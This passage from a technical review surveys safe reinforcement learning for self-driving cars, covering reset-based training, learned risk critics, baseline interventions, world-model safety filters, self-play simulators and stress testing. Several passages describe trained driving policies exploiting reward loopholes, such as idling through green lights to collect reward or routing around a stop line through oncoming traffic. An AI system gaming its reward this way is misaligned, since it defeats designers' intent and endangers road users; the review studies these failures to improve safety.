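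The trigger changes during training. At first the reset policy can return only from nearby states, so the program stops the student early. As the reset policy improves, the program lets the student go further. CISR needed a list of hand-written interventions to loosen its safeguards in this way.

On a small grid, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without slowing learning. On a task where an arm pushes a puck and can knock it out of reach, a higher threshold cut manual resets by a third with nearly the same reward.

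The paper also reports that the method needed half as many manual resets as ordinary training on the puck task, and about a tenth as many for a two-legged robot running along a cliff. These figures are weaker evidence of safety, because ordinary training used a manual reset after every run, whether or not anything had gone wrong.

Reversibility is also a poor measure of safety in traffic. A car that runs a red light without hitting anything can still drive back to where it started, so the method would allow running the light. It might also allow a collision if the reset reward depends only on the car's position, since a car can hit a pedestrian and remain able to drive, as the Cruise car did. But joining a motorway is normally safe, even though the car can't go back the way it came. A designer could withhold the reset reward whenever the car has caused harm, but would then have to define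 harm, which again requires a list of failure modes.

Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats all manual resets as equally bad, although breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach. They also acknowledge that it can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until the robot has been in that state or a similar one.

### Estimating risk from earlier violations

Recovery RL estimates the chance of a violation directly, so the student doesn't have to be able to return to the start. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, split the work between a task policy, which pursues only the reward, and a recovery policy, which pursues only safety. A neural network called the safety critic decides which of them acts. Its estimate $Q$ of the risk of action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ moves towards a target:

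$$Q(s_t,a_t)\leftarrow c_t+(1-c_t)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\right].$$

Here $c_t$ is 1 if the state is a violation and 0 otherwise, and the discount factor $\gamma$ makes distant violations count for less. The next action, $a_{t+1}$, depends on both policies. If the task policy proposes an action whose estimated risk is above a threshold, the recovery policy, which learns to choose low-risk actions, acts instead.

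Suppose a robot is driving towards a wall on a slippery floor. Position B is one step from the wall and position A is two steps away. At B, driving on always hits the wall, and turning away still slides into it half the time. At A, turning away always works. With $\gamma=0.8$ and a threshold of 0.3, values that the researchers used in one navigation task, the estimates settle at:

| Position | Action | Estimated risk |
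|---|---|---|
| Wall | Any | 1 |
| B | Drive on | 0.8 × 1 = 0.80 |
| B | Turn away | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 |
| A | Drive on | 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.32 |
| A | Turn away | 0 |

At B, the estimates for both actions exceed the threshold, so the recovery policy takes over and turns away, which is the better of the two. The estimate for driving on from A is based on that turn and is 0.32, just above the threshold. The recovery policy therefore takes over at A, where turning away still works, although nobody programmed in that the floor was slippery or how early to act.

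The 32% estimate is lower than the real 50% chance of hitting the wall after driving on from A, because discounting shrinks the estimate at every step. In a maze task, the researchers used $\gamma=0.5$ and a threshold of 0.15. With those values, even an unavoidable crash three steps away gets an estimate of only 0.125 and doesn't trigger a recovery.

A car would need a much higher discount factor $\gamma$ than the experiments used, which was between 0.5 and 0.85. At ten decisions a second, a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour needs about 22 steps to stop on a dry road. For a collision that is certain to happen 22 steps ahead to score above 0.3, $\gamma$ has to be about 0.95. But Thananjeyan and colleagues found that when $\gamma$ is too high, the estimated risk spreads so widely that the critic has trouble telling safe states from unsafe ones.

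### Where the violations come from

The safety critic learned from violations before the student started. To collect them for the navigation tasks, the researchers placed the robot at random and steered it into the nearest obstacle. The data for each simulated task contained between 363 and 3,466 violations. In a task where a gripper has to lift one block without toppling others, 1,000 recorded steps worked about as well as 20,000. If violations were equally common in the smaller set, it contained about 18.

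That is a small burden when a violation means a toppled block. For a car, each violation might be a crash, so engineers would have to stage crashes with dummies or take examples from accident records. They would also need a list of failure modes to choose which crashes to stage, although examples are probably easier to supply than exact triggers.

Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with five other safe-learning methods by their ratio of successes to violations. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in simulation. They also tested it on a physical surgical robot, which had to move its tip to within 2 millimetres of a target without touching plastic obstacles, guided only by an overhead camera. Its ratio there was about three times that of the next best method, over three runs per method.

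The table gives the share of violations that happened when the recovery policy was already in control. One version of the policy learned its actions directly, and the other planned them with a learned model of how the robot moves.

| Task | Direct | With a model |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting a block | 95% | 98% |
| Maze, position known | 83% | 86% |
| Maze, camera images | 72% | 58% |
| Lifting a block near a moving arm | 55% | 27% |
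| Surgical robot, camera images | 0% | Not run |

In the ordinary block task, the critic nearly always flagged the danger, but either it did so too late or the recovery policy couldn't prevent the danger. With a moving obstacle or camera images, both of which a car in a city has to deal with, the critic failed to flag more of the dangers. On the surgical robot, it missed every danger that led to a violation.

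### Comparing each action with a safe baseline

A fixed risk threshold causes trouble when every action is risky, as in tile C of the icy corridor, where even the best action had a 20% risk. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, avoid this with a method called SAILR, which compares the student's action with that of a baseline policy known to be safe from the start of the run. SAILR intervenes when

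$$Q(s,a)-Q(s,\mu)>\eta .$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the estimated risk of taking action $a$ and then following the baseline $\mu$, $Q(s,\mu)$ is the risk of following the baseline straight away, and $\eta$ is the margin. If the baseline always heads west and the margin is 5 percentage points, SAILR lets the student go east from C, because that is no riskier than going west. It blocks moves north and south, which carry an 80% risk, and the move east from B, which adds 16 percentage points of risk.

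When SAILR intervenes, the baseline takes control of the robot. In the student's training data, the run ends at that point with a penalty of 1. This lets SAILR use an ordinary learning algorithm instead of the constrained one that CISR needs.

The guarantee limits the chance of failure during training, with later failures counting for less:

$$F_{\text{training}}\le q_0+\frac{\sigma+\eta}{1-\gamma}.$$

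Here $q_0$ is the baseline's estimated chance of failure from the start, and $\sigma$ allows for risk estimates that are too low by up to $\sigma$ per step. With perfect estimates and no margin, the student is as safe as the baseline while it trains. But with $\gamma=0.99$, a margin of 1 percentage point gives a limit of at least 100%, which guarantees nothing. A margin of 0.01 percentage points adds one percentage point to the baseline's risk.

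After training, when the baseline can no longer intervene, the limit on risk rises by $\varepsilon$, the gap between the student's total reward and the best possible total in the modified task. If each step earns at most 1 point, the discounted total can reach 100. Even a student within 0.1 of the best total could exceed the training limit by up to 10 percentage points.

Wagener and colleagues don't assume that the environment's behavior is known, but they do assume that the unsafe states are known, that entering one ends any chance of further reward, and that the baseline is safe from the start. With an emergency brake as a car's baseline, someone still has to estimate what would happen after braking in each scene, including whether the driver behind would stop. Like CISR's guarantee, theirs covers only the unsafe states that the designer listed.

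### A safeguard that worked only during training

Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on two simulated tasks. In one, a point-like robot earns reward for moving fast around a circle with a radius of 5, but must stay within 2.5 of the centre line, so it can't follow the whole circle. The baseline policy brakes to a stop. In the other, a two-legged runner must keep one part of its body within a range of heights. They trained 10 students per method on the first task and 8 on the second, and report "orders of magnitude fewer" safety violations than with standard constrained methods.

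One way to estimate risk for the point robot was to train neural networks on 10 million combinations of state and action, spread evenly over the full range of both. Each example came from trying the action, letting the baseline finish the run, and recording the result. This is practical in a simulator, but nobody could place a real car in 10 million situations, many of them close to an accident.

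The runner experiments also included a simple hand-written trigger, which predicted the body part's height after the next action and intervened if it would leave a slightly narrower range. Students trained with this trigger caused no violations during training, but were consistently unsafe once the safeguard was removed. Students trained with an estimate covering several steps ahead stayed safe.

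The researchers think the simple trigger failed because it left the student no acceptable action in some states. Suppose a path earns 1 point and then reaches such a state, where the student can't avoid a penalty of 1. Because the penalty comes later, discounting makes it slightly smaller than the point already earned, so the path scores higher than a safe one that earns nothing. The student learns to head for the intervention, and it fails when nobody intervenes. A designer who writes triggers by hand therefore has to check that the student has at least one permitted action in every state it can reach.

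### Hazards that are hard to write as formulas

Some dangers are easy to recognise in a picture but hard to define in terms of position and speed. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) gives the example of moving liquids, which neither equations nor current simulators model well enough. Its method uses a *world model*, a neural network that compresses each camera image into a list of numbers called the latent state and predicts how an action will change that state.

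A classifier identifies which latent states are failures. The program then works backwards from those states, as in backward reachability, but uses the world model's predictions instead of equations. This produces a *latent safety filter*, which consists of a score for how close the robot is to an unavoidable failure and a policy that steers away from it. In one experiment the latent state had 544 numbers, far too many for an exact calculation on a grid, so the filter had to learn an approximation.

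With learned triggers, the designer provides examples instead of writing formulas. For a car, someone could label pictures of flooded roads without defining deep water in terms of sensor readings. *AnySafe* (2025) lets the user specify a danger while the robot is running, by supplying an image of what to avoid. During training, it treats any image from the world model's own data as a possible danger, so an image very different from that data may not work as well.

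The filter also depends on what the compression keeps. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safe and an unsafe state can share the same latent state, which forces the filter to treat them alike. If the compression discards whether a distant car's brake lights are on, the filter must either slow down for every distant car or ignore the ones that are braking. Researchers have tried three ways of adding safety labels: training a classifier on top of a finished world model, including the labels when training the world model, and training a separate compression network on the labels alone. The last two encourage the compression to keep details that matter for safety.

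### Costs learned from labels on whole runs

Labelling each moment of a run is a lot of work, and it may not be obvious which moment was the mistake. In *TraCeS*, Low, Gong and Kumar (2025) ask only whether a run, or the run up to some point, is acceptable. Their motivating example is a car leaving its lane, which may be fine at low speed to avoid a pothole but unacceptable at high speed on a clear road. A fixed limit on time outside the lane would be wrong in one of these cases.

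TraCeS estimates the probability that a run of $T$ steps is acceptable as a product with one factor per step, and turns each factor into a cost:

$$\hat P(\text{acceptable})=\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\hat P_t,\qquad \tilde C_t=-\log\hat P_t .$$

If three steps have factors of 1, 0.9 and 0.5, the run has a 45% chance of being acceptable. The steps' costs are 0, 0.11 and 0.69, so the last step accounts for most of the total. The student then learns to keep its average total cost below a limit, which is 0.105 if at least 90% of runs should be acceptable. Low and colleagues assume that a violation can't be undone, so no factor can exceed 1.

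TraCeS was tested on 12 simulated control tasks, using labels that a program generated from a hidden cost. A run was acceptable if its cost was at most 25. Of the eight tasks in the main results, the table counts those where the finished policy's average cost was above 25.

| Method | Information supplied | Tasks above the limit | Labelled runs per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | Cost and limit | 3 of 8 | None |
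| CPPO-PID | Cost and limit | 1 of 8 | None |
| RLSF | Limit and labels | 1 of 8 | 3,244 to 15,227 |
| Simple estimator | Labels | 5 of 8 | 6,000 or 12,000 |
| TraCeS | Labels | 0 of 8 | 2,749 to 5,830 |

TraCeS did well with the least information, although individual runs can exceed the limit even when the average is below it. On four of the tasks, it earned the lowest or second-lowest reward of all the methods. In a small trial, a human labeller judged whether a simulated runner fell within 150 steps, and 100 labelled runs per student were enough for TraCeS to beat RLSF and the simple estimator.

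Labelling is easier than the designer's job in the 2021 note or a safety driver's job of taking over, because the labeller doesn't have to foresee a danger or react to it in time. But the labels come after the event, so a program driving a real car would learn about collisions with cyclists from runs in which the car hit one.

None of the four methods whose experiments are described here (Leave No Trace, Recovery RL, SAILR and TraCeS) was tested in traffic. The closest tasks involve small simulated vehicles circling inside boundaries.

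### Why the estimate fails in unfamiliar situations

Recovery RL's update rule shows what happens when the data contains no example of a danger. If the student has never committed a violation, $c_t$ is 0 at every step, and an estimate of zero risk everywhere satisfies the rule exactly:

$$0+\gamma\times0=0 .$$

More data of the same kind won't correct this. A risk estimate of zero would fit the rule perfectly across a million hours of driving on dry roads, and nothing in the training would raise the estimate for a flooded underpass. A neural network may generalise from other dangers, but the data can't be used to check whether it does so correctly.

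Good safeguards make such examples rarer, as happened with the classifiers trained on human blocking. Recovery RL keeps its original violations in the training data, which should reduce forgetting, but those violations cover only the dangers someone thought to stage.

The recovery policy can make errors in the risk estimates worse because it chooses the action with the lowest estimated risk. Suppose ten actions each have a true risk of 30%, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The lowest of the ten estimates will average about 15%. The policy picks that action because its risk is underestimated, even though it is as risky as the others. Thananjeyan and colleagues reduce this bias by training two safety critics and using the higher estimate. The second critic can't help much when both have learned from data that doesn't include the danger.

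A learned world model adds another source of error. According to *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), a world model can predict plausible but wrong futures in situations poorly covered by its training data. A safety filter that relies on these predictions then underestimates the risk and may fail to prevent even dangers it has learned to recognize.

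### What uncertainty estimates add

To try to detect unfamiliar states, Leave No Trace trains an ensemble of networks, usually 20, that start from different random values. The networks tend to disagree more where they have little data. In most of the experiments, the agent must stop if any one network estimates too low a chance of getting back to a starting state. On the puck task, an agent with a single network failed to learn but still needed many manual resets, while agents with larger ensembles learned the task and needed slightly fewer resets.

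On the small grid, agents that used the most pessimistic network with a high threshold never solved the task, because they stopped exploring. On the robot tasks, it made little difference whether the agent used the most pessimistic network, the average or the most optimistic. Eysenbach and colleagues infer that the ensemble helped mainly by making estimates less biased in new states.

*When World Models Lie* (2026) measures the world model's errors while the robot is running. After each step, the program compares the predicted latent state with the one it gets from the new observation. It uses these errors to build a set of latent states, any of which might be the true one, and acts on the worst safety score in the set. Large recent errors make the set wider and the robot more cautious.

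This should help when conditions worsen gradually, such as when rain makes a car brake less well than predicted. It can't give much warning of a child stepping out from behind a van, because the predictions may have been accurate until then. Similarly, if an ensemble takes compressed images as input and the compression has removed the sign of danger, all the networks receive the same misleading input and may agree on a wrong answer.

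Even after a correct warning, the agent may fail to recover, because the recovery policy learned from the same limited data as the risk estimate and may be just as unreliable in an unfamiliar scene. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that the program could call a human supervisor when recovery is hard to learn. That might have worked in the ordinary block task, where the critic flagged at least 95% of the violations, provided the supervisor had time to act. On the surgical robot, the program would not have called anyone, because the estimated risk was below the threshold before every violation.

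## Finding failures and training in simulation

Learning to estimate risk requires examples of failure, and a failure in a simulator uses only computing time. Researchers can therefore leave out interventions early in training and let the student crash as often as necessary.

### Driving learned by self-play

In *self-play*, a program trains against copies of itself. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) applied this to driving with Gigaflow, a simulator built at Apple. Each simulated world contains up to 150 road users, and the same neural network controls all of them, from pedestrians to lorries. *TerraZero* (2026) points out that the traffic improves as the policy does, so nobody has to design harder exercises.

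One training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. At the researchers' estimate of less than $5 per million kilometres, the run cost less than $8,000. It used no human driving data and no teacher.

The student needed a lot of this practice. In one test, an obstruction forced several motorway lanes to merge into one. After 100 million steps of experience, the simulated cars left their lanes and crashed. After 100 billion steps, they all got through reliably. By then they had driven about 90 million kilometres, roughly the distance covered in the study of Waymo's crash rates.

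The finished policy beat the best specialised systems on three driving benchmarks without training on any of their driving data. It scored 93, 99 and 92 out of 100 on three sets of routes in the CARLA simulator. Gigaflow's training maps were altered versions of CARLA's, so CARLA was not entirely new to the policy. The other two benchmarks, nuPlan and Waymax, use scenes recorded on real roads.

The researchers also let the policy drive among copies of itself, all set to put safety first, and it averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. They cite a US average of about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash for human drivers, but human drivers share the road with some people who are drunk, lost or in a hurry.

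In Waymax, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed every collision and judged that only five were both avoidable and the policy's fault. In most of the others, a simulated car swerved into the policy's car or the scene began with a collision under way. The researchers blamed the policy for none of its 15 collisions in nuPlan.

In CARLA, 20% of the policy's infractions involved pedestrians or cyclists who darted into the road and did not react to the car. The researchers say that avoiding these collisions would require drastic overfitting to this type of scenario. This excuse is less convincing than their others because, although it may be true of CARLA, real children also run into the road without looking.

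### What people still write by hand

Gigaflow's designers wrote no triggers, but they wrote a reward with nine terms. The student earns reward for reaching its goals, staying in its lane and moving forward. It loses reward for collisions, leaving the road, uncomfortable driving, reversing and crossing a stop line at a red light, and it loses a small amount at each time step. Most of the penalties are for failures that somebody had to think of.

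Driving benchmarks define failure differently. CARLA penalises running a red light almost as heavily as hitting another vehicle, while nuPlan's scoring does not account for red lights.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained two policies in a similar way on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they eventually want to use them in a real car. Their reward had no penalty for ignoring a stop sign, partly because their map didn't distinguish stop signs from the much more common yield signs. In CARLA, the policies often drove past stop signs without stopping. The researchers watched 117 of these violations and judged 14% of them dangerous. In most of the others, the car didn't have to give way to another vehicle.

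Listing a failure mode isn't enough if its definition has a gap. The Tartu reward penalised crossing a stop line at a red light, but each line spanned only the lane entering the junction, so the student learned to drive around the end of the line, through the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that the researchers inspected. Most of the others arose because CARLA, unlike the reward, also penalises a car that has crossed the line but hasn't fully entered the junction when the light turns red.

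Designers also have to build the road users who cause the danger. Gigaflow gives each simulated driver its own weights for the reward terms, so some run red lights and a few drive against the traffic. The designers then added two faults by hand, making up to 5% of drivers occasionally fail to see other vehicles and up to 10% brake sharply for no reason. The student therefore learns to expect these faults, but it may not learn to expect a driver who falls asleep and drifts across the road.

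Gigaflow's pedestrians are also crude. According to *SHRED* (2026), Gigaflow uses the same equations, which describe a vehicle with a steering angle, to move pedestrians, cars and cyclists. Real pedestrians can stop abruptly or step sideways. *SHRED* gives vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians separate equations of motion, rewards and goals. This should make the traffic more realistic, but the designer has to write three sets of rules.

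Human data could replace some of this work. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that self-play policies may behave in ways people don't expect and fail to coordinate with them safely. It uses a large model of human driving to reward the policy for driving more like a person. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) combines self-play with a small amount of human driving data. This may help policies learn ordinary courtesy at junctions, but such a small sample is unlikely to contain many rare dangers.

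### Simple and elaborate rewards

If each reward term can have a loophole, a designer might do better with fewer terms. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) tested this in *CaRL* by comparing their reward with that of Roach, a popular driving agent trained in CARLA.

Roach's reward sums separate terms for matching a target speed, position and direction, which hand-written rules calculate at every step. The target speed at a red light is zero, so a stationary car keeps earning reward while it waits. Lights in CARLA often stay red for a long time and green only briefly. Some students learned to sit through the green light and collect more reward at the next red one.

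CaRL rewards only progress along the route:

$$r_t=RC_t\prod_i p_{t,i}-T .$$

$RC_t$ is the percentage of the route completed in that step. Each factor $p_{t,i}$ is 1, or lower if the student breaks a minor rule such as the speed limit. If the student completes 0.2% of the route while breaking a rule with a factor of 0.5, it earns 0.1. A major infraction ends the run, so the student can't earn anything more. $T$ is an extra penalty of 1 for collisions and running red lights. The student can earn at most 100 points per route, and it can't earn any by standing still.

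The table shows average driving scores, out of 100, when the learning algorithm used 256 or 1,024 steps of experience for each update.

| Reward | 256 steps per update | 1,024 steps per update |
|---|---|---|
| Elaborate (Roach) | 34 | 2 |
| Simple (CaRL) | 21 | 38 |

The elaborate reward worked better at the usual update size, probably because it gave the policy more guidance. With larger updates, learning stalled under this reward. On many routes the policies didn't drive at all, which still earned them reward for position and direction. The simple reward worked better with larger updates, which also make it practical to train on many simulators at once. After 300 million steps, CaRL scored 64.

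A hand-written planner still did better, with 73, though it had an unfair advantage because it knew which type of dangerous scenario was coming and had special rules for some of them. But the best rule-based planner also scored slightly higher than CaRL on nuPlan, at 92.8 against 91.3 in recorded traffic and 92.1 against 90.6 in simulated traffic. Jaeger and colleagues argue that hand-written rules won't scale to rare situations. That is plausible, but these benchmarks don't demonstrate it, and CaRL trained on only seven types of dangerous scenario.

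CaRL's reward is simpler because nobody has to specify how to drive. The designers still had to decide what counts as an infraction, which infractions end the run, and how much the others reduce the reward.

### Searching for failures automatically

A student in ordinary simulated traffic may take a very long time to meet a rare danger. *Adaptive stress testing* looks for such dangers deliberately. It keeps the driving policy fixed and searches for events that make it crash:

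1. The designer chooses what the search may change at each step, such as a pedestrian's acceleration, another car's braking or an error in a sensor reading.
2. The designer gives each possible change a probability, from traffic data or by assumption.
3. A search program, often itself a reinforcement learning agent, picks a sequence of changes and runs the simulation.
4. The program scores the result. A crash scores well, a near miss scores better than a wide one, and unlikely changes reduce the score.
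5. The program uses the score to choose the next sequence, and repeats this many times.

If $x_t$ is the change at step $t$, the search looks for

$$\max_{x_1,\dots,x_T}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t|s_t)\quad\text{subject to the run reaching an unsafe state.}$$

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the best solution is the most likely sequence that ends in a crash. Suppose the search finds two ways to hit a pedestrian. In one, she suddenly starts to run, with a probability of 1 in 1,000. In the other, the sensors miss her three times in a row, with a probability of 1 in 20 each time, or 1 in 8,000 overall. The first scores about −6.9 and the second about −9.0, so the designer should look at the running pedestrian first. Without the probabilities, the search might return a very unlikely crash, such as one in which every car in the street swerves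 at the student at once.

*Adversarial scenario generation* is a broader term for methods that construct difficult scenes, with or without such probabilities. The scenes must be survivable, or the student learns nothing from them. In *Pictura*, Yin (2026) describes a form of self-play in which a teacher proposes hard but solvable scenes, making the student better at handling rare situations.

After finding a crash, a designer can replay it, identify the last moment at which braking would have prevented it, and write a trigger that fires before then. The designer can also start training runs from that scene, and change the reward if the student had no reason to avoid the crash. Either way, the designer needs to repeat the search, because a retrained student may fail somewhere else.

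Sisask and colleagues did much of this process by hand. They built 64 scenes in which a pedestrian waits at a crossing, and their policy stopped in 39% of them. When the pedestrian was already crossing, the policy drove over the crossing in front of them in 15% of the scenes. The researchers suggest adding a penalty for passing a waiting pedestrian.

The researchers also built 63 scenes in which a car on a side road and a car on the main road would collide if neither slowed down. There were no collisions, but in 59% of the scenes the car on the main road gave way, even though it had priority. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed who gave way in only one scene, so the policy had probably not learned what the lines mean. The same policy was driving both cars, and a human driver on the main road might not have given way. Fixing this with a reward is difficult because the researchers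 haven't found a general way for a program to detect whether a car has yielded at a stop line.

No search of this kind can show that the list of failures is complete. It covers only the changes the designer allowed and detects only the failures the designer defined. For example, it can't find the flooded underpass if the simulator doesn't model water. Even within those limits, it can try only a tiny fraction of the possibilities. The five road users who had 243 combinations of moves in one step have about $5\times10^{47}$ sequences in a two-second scene of 20 steps. The $3/n$ rule doesn't help either, because it requires independent random trials and the search's trials are selected deliberately. If a search finds no failures, the policy may be safe, or the search program may be poor at finding them.

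### Ordering tasks by safety

Simulated practice can also begin with tasks in which failure is unlikely. *Safety-Prioritizing Curricula for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Koprulu, Simão and colleagues, 2025) presents Safe Curriculum Generation (SCG), in which a teacher chooses the student's tasks but never rescues the student, unlike CISR's teacher, which chooses among resets. For example, the SCG teacher might start a learner driver on a street with no cars or pedestrians.

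An ordinary curriculum moves towards harder tasks as the student's reward rises, but it doesn't account for safety. In one experiment, a simulated robot had to cross a maze without entering hazardous areas. An earlier method, CURROT, placed many of the early practice goals inside those areas because the areas lay between the starting point and the final goals. For those practice goals, the student had to either enter a hazard or fail the task.

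SCG works in three phases:

1. It favours tasks in which the student has incurred little *cost*, the measure of unsafe behaviour.
2. Once the typical cost is low enough, it favours tasks in which the student earns a high reward.
3. Once the typical reward is also high enough, it moves towards the final tasks, keeping to those in which the student is both safe and successful.

At each stage, it looks for the mix of tasks closest to the final one in which every task $x$ satisfies

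$$V_r(x)\ge\zeta\quad\text{and}\quad V_c(x)\le\tilde D .$$

$V_r$ and $V_c$ are the student's expected reward and cost, and $\zeta$ and $\tilde D$ are thresholds that the designer sets. If the thresholds are 0.6 and 1, a quiet street with an expected reward of 0.7 and an expected cost of 0.5 qualifies, but a junction with an expected reward of 0.8 and an expected cost of 3 doesn't, because its cost is above the threshold.

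The main experiments used the maze and two tasks with simulated robots, one driving to a goal and the other pushing a box. Koprulu and colleagues compared SCG with five existing curriculum methods, two versions of CURROT modified to consider safety, and training on the final tasks from the start. They repeated training ten times in the maze and five times on each of the other tasks. Only SCG reached both zero cost and the highest success rate on all three tasks. Among the methods that learned each task safely, it also behaved unsafely the least during training. Some other methods behaved at least as safely in the maze, but didn't reliably learn to finish it.

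The researchers measured safety in training by adding up the cost above the allowed limit, which was zero in these tasks. This total doesn't measure how often a robot entered a hazard, so it isn't directly comparable with the number of falls on Frozen Lake. The total was above zero. SCG reduces unsafe behaviour during training but doesn't guarantee a limit on it, and Koprulu and colleagues warn that SCG may need several rounds to find safe tasks if the first ones are unsafe.

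This method is useful for cars because it doesn't require teleporting the student out of danger. But the teacher must be able to control the scene, which is possible in a simulator or on a test track but not on a public street. The designer also has to define the cost function and choose which features of the scene the teacher can vary, and the curriculum won't include wet roads if rain isn't one of those features.

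### From simulation to the road

Neither Gigaflow nor CaRL has shown that its policy works in a real car. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues write that their work was "entirely in simulation" and that claims about the physical world will have to wait. Jaeger and colleagues leave real-world transfer to future work, and Delavari and colleagues list it among the open problems in their review of CARLA research. No one has directly measured how much worse these policies would drive on a road, but there is some indirect evidence.

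A policy trained in one simulator can drive poorly in another. The Tartu policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA until Sisask and colleagues randomly varied, during training, how strongly the simulated cars responded to steering and acceleration. Even then, the policies scored only 17 to 30 on the three sets of routes where Gigaflow scored above 90. The change of simulator can't explain all of that gap, since the Tartu networks were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and trained on much less driving.

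Simulated traffic also behaves differently from real traffic. In nuPlan, Jaeger and colleagues replayed the routes of real human drivers. The routes scored 93.5 in the recorded traffic, but 80.3 when simulated cars that react to their surroundings replaced the recorded ones. The part of the score that covers collisions fell from 98.8 to 85.6. The recorded routes no longer fitted the traffic because the simulated cars moved differently from the real ones.

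The simulated physics can leave out dangers too. On the slipperiest road in the Tartu simulator, a car braking from 50 kilometres an hour stops in about 27 metres, compared with about 96 metres on the icy road in the earlier braking example. Tartu has icy winters, so a policy trained in this simulator would be unprepared for the city's roads for several months of the year.

Gigaflow also simplifies perception. Its student receives a list of nearby road users with their positions and speeds, and the simulator doesn't explicitly model objects that block the view. It does add noise and limit how many road users the student can observe, and the policy coped with the hidden objects in the recorded scenes of nuPlan and Waymax. But a student trained on such a list may never have to learn that a child could be behind a parked van. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports self-play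 that learns directly from simulated camera images, which are closer to what a real car receives.

Even if a policy transferred perfectly from simulation to the road, the car would still need onboard protection. Suppose Gigaflow's policy averaged 3 million kilometres between incidents on the road. Waymo's fleet drove about that far every week in autumn 2025, so a fleet of that size would still have roughly one incident a week.

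Like the hard reset on Frozen Lake, a strict safeguard suits a student that already has some skill better than it suits a beginner. A car trained in simulation would set off safeguards less often than a beginner would, so a designer could give it wide, cautious triggers for its first months on real roads. These triggers shouldn't rely on the simulator's assumptions. If the emergency brake is also designed on the assumption that the car can always stop in 27 metres, it will fail on the same icy street as the student.
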